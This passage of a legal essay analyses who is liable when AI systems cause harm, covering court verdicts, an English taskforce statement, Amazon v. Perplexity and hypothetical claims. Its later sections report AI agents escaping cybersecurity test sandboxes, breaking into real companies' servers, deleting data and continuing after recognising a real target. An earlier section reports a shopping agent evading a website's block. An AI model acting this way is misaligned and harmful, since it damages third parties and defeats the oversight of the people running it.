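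Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The three states' attorneys general want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. Business groups argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

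In the second case, a young woman, Kaley G.M., said that the design of Instagram and YouTube had made her addicted to them as a child. On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent in designing the apps and in failing to warn of their dangers, and awarded her $3 million in compensation. It also found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*. Meta owes 70% of each award, or $4.2 million in total, and Google owes the remaining $1.8 million. Two of the twelve jurors disagreed on negligence, but a civil verdict in California needs only nine votes.

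Her lawyers focused on design because Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that after the verdict Google said it would appeal and Meta was weighing its options. No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps the parties in many similar lawsuits estimate what their claims are worth. Meta might settle other cases because of it, but another jury could clear the company on the same evidence. A verdict binds only the parties, and jurors don't give reasons that a later judge could follow. The first binding precedent from these three cases may come from the Eleventh Circuit, and it would bind only federal trial courts in that circuit's three states. Florida's Supreme Court could still disagree, because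 product liability is state law.

Foreseeability was a smaller obstacle in all three cases than it would be for software that acts in unplanned ways. Carmakers know that drivers look away from the road, and it is easy to foresee that a lonely teenager may become attached to a character that talks like a person. The claimants could therefore blame the companies for not allowing for how people behave. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer system, the harder question is what the developer should have expected from the software itself. California bars the defence that an AI acted alone, but this doesn't settle the question because defendants there can still dispute foreseeability.

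### A defendant without money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators. It was losing $8–9 million a month in August. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that its debts exceed $50 million.

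The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the company. A family suing over a child's death becomes one of its creditors, normally an unsecured one. Lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy. Unsecured creditors share whatever is left in proportion to their claims. If $10 million were left for $40 million in unsecured claims, a family with a $4 million claim would receive $1 million. The filings Bot Mutiny saw do not cover how the company will treat the lawsuits.

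When it filed, the company planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney, according to Law360. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of old claims, so the families probably couldn't sue a new owner for what happened before the sale. They may still be able to claim on the company's insurance.

A bankruptcy doesn't normally protect other defendants, so Conway's ruling on Google is important for similar claims. But Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, as Tesla had to, whereas in France a victim can recover the whole sum from anyone at fault. If a Florida jury put 80% of the blame on a bankrupt developer and 20% on Google, the family could recover only a fifth of its damages from Google. Refining negligence law wouldn't solve this problem, but it would help to require operators to buy insurance, as Abdou proposes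 for the Emirates.

### England's legal statement on AI harms

English courts have had few such cases, so the fullest account of how they might decide them is the legal statement of 7 July 2026, which six barristers drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The statement covers unintentional harm. It does not cover how AI systems form contracts, so it would not help a judge with a dispute like the one between Quoine and B2C2.

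It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to A&O Shearman, the drafters associate autonomy with an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the result. The definition covers systems built in quite different ways, and it doesn't say how unpredictable a system has to be. This vagueness does little harm here, because the rules of negligence apply whether or not the defendant's software meets the definition. It would be a serious fault in a statute that made liability depend on whether software counts as "AI".

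The Taskforce agrees that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, but the final version of the statement adds that a company can still be liable under a non-delegable duty, which it can't escape by giving the work to someone else. Employers owe such a duty to their workers, and hospitals owe one to their patients. A hospital trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to claim a contribution from the developer. This is one of the statement's most useful points for claimants, because the patient doesn't have to work out which firm in the chain to sue. But in English law a non-delegable duty is usually a duty to ensure that reasonable care is taken, so if the developer was careful too, the trust could argue that nobody breached it.

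On causation, the statement covers more than the *Fairchild* exception. If a defendant's breach left a gap in the evidence, a judge can treat the victim's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Court of Appeal did this in 2010 in the case of a seaman whose employer had never measured the noise on its ships. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that the same could happen to a developer who should have recorded a system's inputs but didn't. The drafters also suggest experiments that compare how a system behaves with different inputs or safeguards. Such experiments suit software better than most causes of accidents because an expert can rerun it, provided somebody kept the version that did the harm.

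A developer might also argue that the AI system's own decision broke the chain of causation between the developer's work and the injury. The Taskforce compares such a system to a child, whose limited autonomy doesn't usually break the chain even when the child acts deliberately. Commenting on the draft, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026) warned that judges might still treat a system's learned behaviour as a new cause, leaving a "justice gap" in which nobody is liable. The comparison with a child should help courts avoid that result, but the Taskforce concedes that judges may find it hard to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable without developing the existing rules.

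### Professionals and general-purpose models

A professional is negligent if she falls below the standard that a responsible body of her profession would accept. The Taskforce thinks that someone using AI for clients is likely to fall below it if she doesn't check that the system suits the task or review what it produces. She may also be at fault if she doesn't tell clients she is using it.

It also thinks that failing to use AI can be negligent, for example when a radiologist does without a system that is extremely good at finding tumours, or a solicitor never suggests an AI tool for searching a huge set of documents. The injury lawyers objected that the radiologist example is too simple, because a new tool becomes part of the required standard only after large studies and clinical guidelines support it. They are probably right about the timing, because a radiologist is hard to fault for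 working without the tool while other responsible radiologists still do, even if her patients would have been better off with it.

Whether the developer of a general-purpose model is liable depends on how it could have expected people to use the model. The Taskforce thinks that such developers would mostly not be liable, but that one could owe a duty where both the use and the harm were foreseeable. Mandagere links this to *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian lawsuit over another teenager's suicide, which was still under way in July 2026. The family says that ChatGPT encouraged him, while OpenAI says that it directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. A developer can hardly argue now that it could not have foreseen distressed teenagers confiding in chatbots, so such a case would depend mostly on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

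According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce considers a developer unlikely to be liable when someone deliberately misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have stopped the misuse. The Taskforce compares such a developer to a knife maker, who knows that some customers will commit crimes with the knives. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misusing a powerful model can do far more widespread harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for abuse and block users, which a knife maker cannot do after a sale. The exception for developers who could and should have stopped the misuse could therefore be quite wide.

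### What a judge can do with the statement

A judge can adopt or reject the statement's reasoning, but must follow the decisions of higher courts where they conflict with it. Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find the statement persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). It will probably have more effect outside court, where a lawyer advising on a settlement can use it as a careful account of what a judge is likely to hold. The statement cannot change the wording of the 1987 product liability act, and only the Supreme Court or Parliament could turn *Fairchild* into a general rule for opaque software.

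The statement also covers questions that depend on facts, which it can't fully answer. The Taskforce's 2019 statement dealt with whether cryptoassets are property, a legal question that a judge could answer by adopting the drafters' view. Whether the pool firm should have fitted an alarm depends on the software, the cost of the alarm and what other developers did. Nadia would need expert evidence and the firm's documents to prove any of it. The injury lawyers make a similar point about a fridge that catches fire after a software update. The owner still has the fridge but probably can't access the software.

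The Supreme People's Court's Opinions also lack the force of law, but they have more weight in China because they come from the country's highest court. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the Taskforce, is England's most senior civil judge, but the Taskforce's statement is not a judgment of his court. The drafters consulted the public and revised the statement, though no claimant and defendant argued over it.

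### Is negligence enough?

Negligence requires only reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable can change from year to year without new legislation. A developer who does the sensible tests owes nothing, so it has a reason to do them. In a 2024 RAND report on American tort liability for large-scale AI damage, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argue that developers who don't follow the industry's leading safety practices may substantially increase their liability. Herbosch's comparison with medicine also supports using negligence, since courts have long judged doctors' care without knowing exactly why a patient died. The verdicts against Tesla and Meta show that jurors can assess complicated technology and will award large sums.

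Those verdicts also show how burdensome a claim is. Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict and still faces an appeal, and the Los Angeles trial lasted almost seven weeks. Lawyers will take on such a case for a death or a long illness, but Chen, the noodle-shop owner with the 6,000 yuan tax penalty, would do no better in London or Los Angeles than in Chengdu. In CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026), the chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, calls for making it easier to prove causation when AI does harm.

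Courts could reduce that problem by ordering developers to disclose test results and by drawing conclusions against those who kept no records. They can do less about a more basic weakness in negligence law, which is that liability depends on what a careful developer would have known. The less anyone knows about how a new system behaves, the less its developer may have to pay for. If nobody was careless, the injured person bears the loss, even though the developer chose to release the system and earns money from it.

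A claimant can answer that releasing a system whose behaviour nobody can predict is careless in itself. The Taskforce partly supports this, since it considers developers and deployers highly likely to be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But every learning system is somewhat unpredictable, so a judge who always accepted the argument would in effect be imposing strict liability, a step English judges have mostly left to Parliament. Nadia should win because people have known for decades about the harm bad air at a pool can do. If the system had hurt her in a way no engineer had ever seen, she would probably lose, but the next victim would find it easier to win because that kind of harm would then be known.

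## Amazon v. Perplexity and whose act an agent's act is

When one company's software keeps visiting another company's website uninvited, American lawyers have sometimes used a much older common-law wrong called trespass to chattels. It covers deliberate interference with someone else's movable property, such as a cart, a dog or a server. Unlike Nadia, the injured swimmer, the owner doesn't have to prove that somebody was careless, but she does have to prove harm. She can't sue a stranger just for touching her cart, although a landowner can sue someone just for walking across her field.

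### Robots at eBay and emails at Intel

Bidder's Edge ran a website that compared prices across online auctions. It collected the prices with robots, programs that fetch web pages automatically, which visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay objected and blocked the robots' internet addresses, so Bidder's Edge sent them through other computers. In May 2000 Ronald Whyte, a federal judge in California, ordered the company to stop using robots on eBay's site without permission. The robots accounted for only about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, and eBay had not shown that they slowed the site for customers. Whyte thought it was enough that they used some of eBay's capacity without permission. He reasoned that if he allowed this, other companies would send robots too, until the site slowed down or crashed.

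The California Supreme Court took a stricter view of harm in *Intel v. Hamidi* in 2003. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over nearly two years. Intel told him to stop, but he got round its filters. The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three. It held that trespass to goods requires damage to the computer system or interference with how it works, or a threat of either. The time employees spent reading the emails did not count, because the emails' content caused that loss and the computers worked normally throughout. The majority interpreted the eBay ruling as a case about threatened overload.

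After *Hamidi*, a website owner in California can use trespass to goods against large numbers of bots, but probably not against a program that loads a few pages to buy one item. Amazon relied on other law when it sued Perplexity over such a program.

### A browser that shops

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy things on Amazon while the user is logged in to her own account.

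Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity, within 24 hours, released a version of Comet that evaded it. Perplexity also declined to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, the short text that identifies a browser to a website. Doing so would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

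Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. It argues that apps which buy from other businesses should operate openly and accept a business's refusal to deal with them, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also complains that the Assistant gives customers a worse shopping experience and puts their data at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, and that users' passwords stay on their own devices. CX Dive reported that it also accused Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor, to have an assistant". Amazon is developing a similar tool, "Buy For Me", which shops across other brands.

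Amazon sued under two computer-access statutes rather than general tort law. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is a criminal law against hacking that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation, and so obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of responding to an intrusion can count towards that sum, so Amazon did not need to show that its servers had slowed down, which *Hamidi* would have required. The other statute is a Californian law with a similar purpose.

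On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, which kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The users' consent was not enough in that case, and Chesney thought it was not enough here. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended her order before it took effect.

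### Who entered Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026 three appeal judges lifted the order. Their reasoning depends on how the Assistant works. Suppose Dana tells it to reorder four bags of dog food. Her browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers, where an AI chooses the next step and sends back an instruction, such as which product to click on. The Assistant follows the instruction in Dana's browser, which loads the next page from Amazon. This repeats until the dog food is ordered, without Perplexity's servers ever contacting Amazon's.

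In an earlier case the Supreme Court had held that accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it. The judges concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers, either directly or by using the Assistant. In the opinion, quoted at length in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", while the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity. The Californian statute defines access more broadly, but the judges reached the same conclusion because they thought it was still aimed at the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

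The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be criminals for helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress intended that.

Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whether it is the user's tool or Perplexity's. Dana chose the dog food, but Perplexity's servers determined every click. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in itself. That description seems at least as natural as the one the court adopted. But the rule of lenity is a good reason to choose the reading that doesn't make people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

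The result also depends heavily on where the browser runs. If Perplexity ran it on its own servers, Perplexity might be the one accessing Amazon's servers, even though Dana would have typed the same request and received the same dog food. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents visit. It makes sense to consider the browser's location under a law against unauthorized computer access, but that location has little to do with who should pay if the order goes wrong.

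The judges kept their ruling narrow. They wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access to its site through its terms of service. They did not overrule *Power Ventures*, which was mostly about authorisation, not about who had accessed Facebook.

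They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They reasoned that if the Assistant made shopping worse, users would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports their view that an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology for no good reason.

### The case since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. MLex (2026) summarises Amazon's argument that website owners are entitled to protect themselves and the public against agents' "rogue actions" and are best placed to do so. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

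The August ruling concerned only the preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit went back to Chesney's court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of wrongly telling the appeal judges that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon can show that they did, the August ruling will help Perplexity much less, because the judges relied on there being no such contact. Chesney does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

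Constantin also notes that Amazon now relies on contract law more than hacking law. The day before it filed the complaint, Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a message telling shoppers that unauthorised agents violate the conditions of use they agreed to. An earlier case suggests that relying on contract law could work. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the data company hiQ was probably not hacking when it collected public data from LinkedIn. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

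But hiQ had broken an agreement of its own. Here, Amazon's customers agreed to its conditions, so if they are the ones who enter the site, they are also the ones who break its rules. Amazon could sue Dana, though she has caused it almost no loss and suing customers is bad for business. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees users' legal exposure as one of the hard policy questions in the case. He does not want websites to impose contract terms that ordinary people must study before each visit, but he also asks why the law should ignore Amazon's clearly stated wishes.

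A claim against Perplexity for inducing customers to break their contracts seems more promising. This tort requires that the defendant knew of the contract and deliberately caused the breach. Amazon had repeatedly told Perplexity that agents were not allowed, so knowledge would be easy to prove. The August ruling helps Amazon here, because a user who enters the site with a forbidden agent is breaking her own agreement. Perplexity would answer that its users need no persuading, and Amazon would have to prove a loss, which was the weak part of its case in August. Trespass to goods is still possible in theory, but Amazon would have to show that assistants like Dana's interfere with how its servers work.

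### When the assistant buys the wrong thing

Suppose the Assistant misreads the page and orders Dana forty bags of dog food at $60 each. She expected to pay $240, but Amazon charges her $2,400.

Dana is probably bound. Amazon received an order from her account and had no particular reason to doubt it, since some customers have many dogs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that California and nearly every other state have adopted, supports this conclusion. It attributes an electronic order to a person if the order was her act, and the drafters explained in their commentary that this includes the acts of a program she uses as her tool. The Act lets consumers undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's program, but not if the seller gave them a chance to correct the error, and Amazon displays the quantity before checkout. Amazon might well take the bags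 back anyway, but a shop that doesn't accept returns could keep her money.

If Dana had sent a human shopper to buy four bags, she would have a better defence. An agent who exceeds his instructions binds his principal only if she led the seller to believe he had authority. If the shopper worked for an agency, the agency would usually be liable for his carelessness too. In public, Perplexity compared the Assistant to hired help, but in court it compared the software to the Safari browser filling in an address. The Safari comparison is much safer for Perplexity, because nobody is liable for a tool the way an employer is liable for an employee.

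Dana can still try to recover the extra $2,160 from Perplexity. She has a contract with the company, but terms for AI services commonly exclude or cap liability for the AI's mistakes. A negligence claim would also be difficult, because courts are usually reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, especially between parties to a contract. She also needs evidence of what happened. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, notes that the records of an agent's work may be split between the user's device and the AI provider's servers. Dana can probably find her own request, but the instruction to order forty bags came from Perplexity. She will therefore usually bear the loss herself. That seems the wrong result, because Perplexity can test for such errors and spread their cost over all its users, while Dana can catch them only by watching the screen, which the Assistant is meant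 to make unnecessary.

The position is different when the loss falls on a stranger. Suppose the Assistant, without being asked, posts a review under Dana's name saying a small seller's dog food is poisonous. The seller loses his customers and sues her. The August ruling doesn't help him, because it settles who entered the website, not who was careless. To win damages for defamation, he would generally have to show at least that Dana was negligent, and a person who asks for dog food has little reason to expect a false review. He has a better claim against Perplexity for letting the Assistant publish without asking the user first. Several people can be at fault for one loss, so Perplexity couldn't defend itself just by saying the review was Dana's act.

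The idea that the user operates the tool could be worse for Dana in France. If a French court accepted that software is a thing, Perplexity would quote the American judges to argue that Dana was the Assistant's custodian. She could reply that Perplexity had kept custody, as a firm does when it hires out a car with a driver, and her argument seems stronger.

Perplexity's argument about intention is weaker when an agent departs from its instructions. Perplexity told the appeal judges that any intention to enter the protected parts of Amazon's site was the user's, because the Assistant acts at her direction. But if the Assistant looked for a discount in a part of a shop's system that customers may not enter, Dana would not have intended that. Under the August reasoning, Perplexity would not have entered the system either, and the Assistant is not a person, so perhaps nobody would have broken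 the federal statute. HaystackID reports that the judges recognised that more autonomous systems could present different facts. A shop harmed this way would probably have to sue in negligence, where it would need to prove only that Dana or Perplexity should have taken more care to prevent the entry, not that anyone intended it.

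## An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's systems

Dana's search for a discount is invented, but in 2026 several AI companies admitted that their agents had entered real businesses' computers during tests of how well the models could hack. The companies had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions include, but nobody had told the agents to attack these businesses. No court appears to have ruled on any of the incidents yet.

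### What the companies disclosed

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents running on two OpenAI models, one of which OpenAI never intended to release, got into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that the agents were probably OpenAI's, and informed the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). In an August technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents had reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, seen credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

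The news prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three intrusions, and a September assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had nearly the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
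- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped once it recognised that the target was real.
- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outsider's system, changed its settings and read one person's private information.

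Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environment. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so a company in their position may not know it has a claim.

Meta has also said that one of its models hacked a real system before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems, The Indian Express reported.

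### Lawsuits, but not by the victims

None of the companies the agents attacked appears to have sued. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and for the agents' records, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Other parties have gone to court in San Francisco, but they are not seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It wants an order forbidding the company to enter computers without permission, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Private claimants can sue under California's unfair competition statute only if they have lost money or property themselves. To meet that requirement, LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. The state's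 Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

LASST also relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly enters a computer without permission or causes somebody else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. AB 316 only removes that defence, so LASST still has to prove that somebody at OpenAI knew about the access or deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

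On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants orders to end the practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and any profits OpenAI made from those practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua, it also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but told the public about only 27. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

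OpenAI's own report supports the state's argument about foreseeability. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff decided the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff took a piece of internal software offline after finding that agents had taken it over. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication with each other. Even if a jury believes that, it might still find the company careless.

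### One intrusion under the codes

Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills on a practice network. A contractor was supposed to disconnect the network from the internet but forgot, and nobody at the developer checked. The agent enters the booking system of Ingrid's ferry company, which has nothing to do with the test, and deletes the summer's reservations. Her computers still work, but she spends €8,000 rebuilding the records and loses €32,000 in fares.

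In France, Ingrid has a good claim for fault under article 1240. A reasonable firm would not switch off the safeguards of an agent that can break into computers and then take a contractor's word that the network is sealed. Anthropic wrote that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped expose its problem sooner. The contractor's mistake does not excuse the developer, because each party at fault is liable for the full loss. French law also compensates lost fares like any other loss. Ingrid will need the developer's records, and under article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure a judge can order their disclosure even before she sues.

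Under article 1242, she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The developer was the agent's custodian because it ran the agent and could stop it, and an agent that attacks a bystander is behaving abnormally. The bar on suing producers under this clause shouldn't protect the developer, because product liability covers only products that have been released, and this agent was still in the laboratory. The remaining doubt is whether software counts as a "thing", which gives her lawyer enough reason to plead fault as well.

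Article 178 of the Egyptian code raises the same doubt about whether software is a thing, but otherwise suits Ingrid's case better than Salma's. An agent that can hack and has no safeguards is dangerous by nature. The developer can't call the contractor's mistake unforeseeable, since a very alert person would have checked the connection. If the judge decides that software is not a thing, Ingrid can still prove fault under article 163.

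A Chinese judge would apply article 1165 with the factors from September 2026. The agent was highly autonomous and could seriously harm outsiders, the precaution was cheap and technically ordinary, and Ingrid could not foresee or control the damage. The developer might argue that it could not predict its model's output, which the Hangzhou judges accepted for a chatbot. That argument is weak here because the test was meant to find out what the agent could break into. It is less certain which rights the agent infringed, because article 127 of the Civil Code leaves the protection of data to other laws. Ingrid would probably win anyway, since the developer breached a basic duty of care.

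### Negligence and pure economic loss

In England or the United States, Ingrid can easily show that the developer was careless and that this caused her loss. After July 2026, a developer can hardly claim that an agent's escape from a test was unforeseeable. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards. The developer's best defence is that it owed her no duty because her loss was purely economic.

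Common-law judges generally refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence because one careless act can cost a huge number of people money. In a 1972 English case, contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts while the power was off. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2019, after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. Local businesses that lost customers could not sue the gas company in negligence for the lost income.

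Ingrid's claim therefore depends on whether the agent damaged her property. If her records are property, she is like the owner of the spoiled metal, and can claim the €8,000 and probably the fares she lost because of the deletion. Ingrid could cite a 1991 case in which the English Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because he had altered the magnetic particles on a university's disks. Parliament had already changed that criminal rule for later cases, so the developer could argue against relying on it. If the agent had only copied her customer list and a rival had used it, her loss would be purely economic and she would probably recover nothing in negligence.

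The rule makes sense for a severed cable, where nobody can predict how many shops will lose business, but much less sense for an agent that enters one company's system, because the developer's liability is limited to the systems the agent enters. The rule would also be an obstacle for Hugging Face if it sued in negligence, since the harm the companies have described is largely copied code and exposed credentials.

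### Whose entry it was

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity helps Ingrid at first. If an agent is only a tool, its user is the one who enters a computer, and here the user is the developer. The developer's servers also contacted Ingrid's directly, while the judges believed Perplexity's servers had not done this with Amazon's. Her loss is above the $5,000 minimum.

But the federal statute requires intentional access, and nobody at the developer knew that the agent had left the network. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, noted that its target was a real company and carried on. That note would be evidence of intent if a human hacker had written it, but the law treats the agent as a tool, which can't have intent. The statute also excludes civil claims for negligent software design. California courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of their state's computer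 crime law, but that law still requires knowledge.

The table summarises the likely results for Ingrid, treating each rule separately. It is analysis of an invented case, not law.

| Rule | Probably met | Doubtful | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French fault, article 1240 | Fault, causation, recoverable loss | Proof, if records are missing | She recovers, perhaps less a share for her own poor security |
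| French custody, article 1242 | Custodian, abnormal behaviour | Whether software is a "thing" | Uncertain |
| Egypt, article 178 | Control, need for special care | Whether software is a "thing" | Uncertain, with fault under article 163 as a fallback |
| China, article 1165 | Fault, causation | Which protected interest the agent infringed | She probably recovers |
| Common-law negligence | Breach, causation, foreseeable harm | Duty, if the loss is purely economic | Full recovery only if the records count as property |
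| Ninth Circuit's reasoning on computer access | Entry by the developer, sufficient loss | Intention | The claim probably fails |

### A private person with a free model

Now suppose the agent belongs to Kurt, a retired teacher. He runs it on his own computer with a downloaded open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the files so that anyone can run it. He asks the agent to collect ferry timetables for his hiking club. It gets into Ingrid's system and deletes the reservations.

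The fault rules now work badly. Kurt may have been careless if he ignored warnings or let the agent do anything, but a judge could find that a reasonable amateur would have done the same. The Chinese factors also favour him because he had little ability to foresee the harm. In England he would also argue that he owed Ingrid no duty. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Kurt himself entered her system, but he didn't intend to.

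The custody rules work better, if software counts as a "thing", because Kurt runs the agent and can switch it off. He would then owe Ingrid €40,000 without having done anything wrong. That is harsh, but French home insurance usually includes private liability cover, and his policy might cover this kind of accident.

A claim against the model's developer is unlikely to succeed. The developer never knew about Kurt, and China's Opinions allow judges to clear developers of liability if they give away their code and disclose its risks. Europe's new product liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers deleted data, but not data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover Ingrid's reservations even if Kurt had paid for the model.

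### An agent that deletes its user's data

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, the company using it. Suppose Ingrid had used a commercial AI agent to tidy her bookings, and it had deleted them all.

If the agent harms the provider's own customer, she cannot rely on computer-access law because she let the agent in. The French rule that makes people liable for things in their custody doesn't help her either, because she may be the custodian herself, and in France someone who has a contract with the defendant normally cannot bring a tort claim for its breach. The contract also largely displaces claims for fault and negligence, and its terms probably cap the provider's liability. French judges can strike out a cap that deprives the provider's main promise of its substance, and Chinese law voids clauses that exclude liability for property loss caused by gross negligence.

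The outcome then depends on whether a careful provider would have let the agent delete a whole season's reservations without asking Ingrid first. The provider may reply that she had given the agent permission to delete records. Her passengers can claim against her regardless of what the agent did, because she promised them seats.

### When nobody knows whose agent did it

Victims may also be unable to identify a defendant. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI told it whose agents were probably responsible. Anthropic found signs that others had already been inside the company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked, and it suspects they were other AI instances. Suppose a travel agency, a hotel and a price-comparison site all have agents that can change bookings in Ingrid's system. One night, while all three agents are active, the reservations disappear, and the surviving records do not show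 which agent deleted them.

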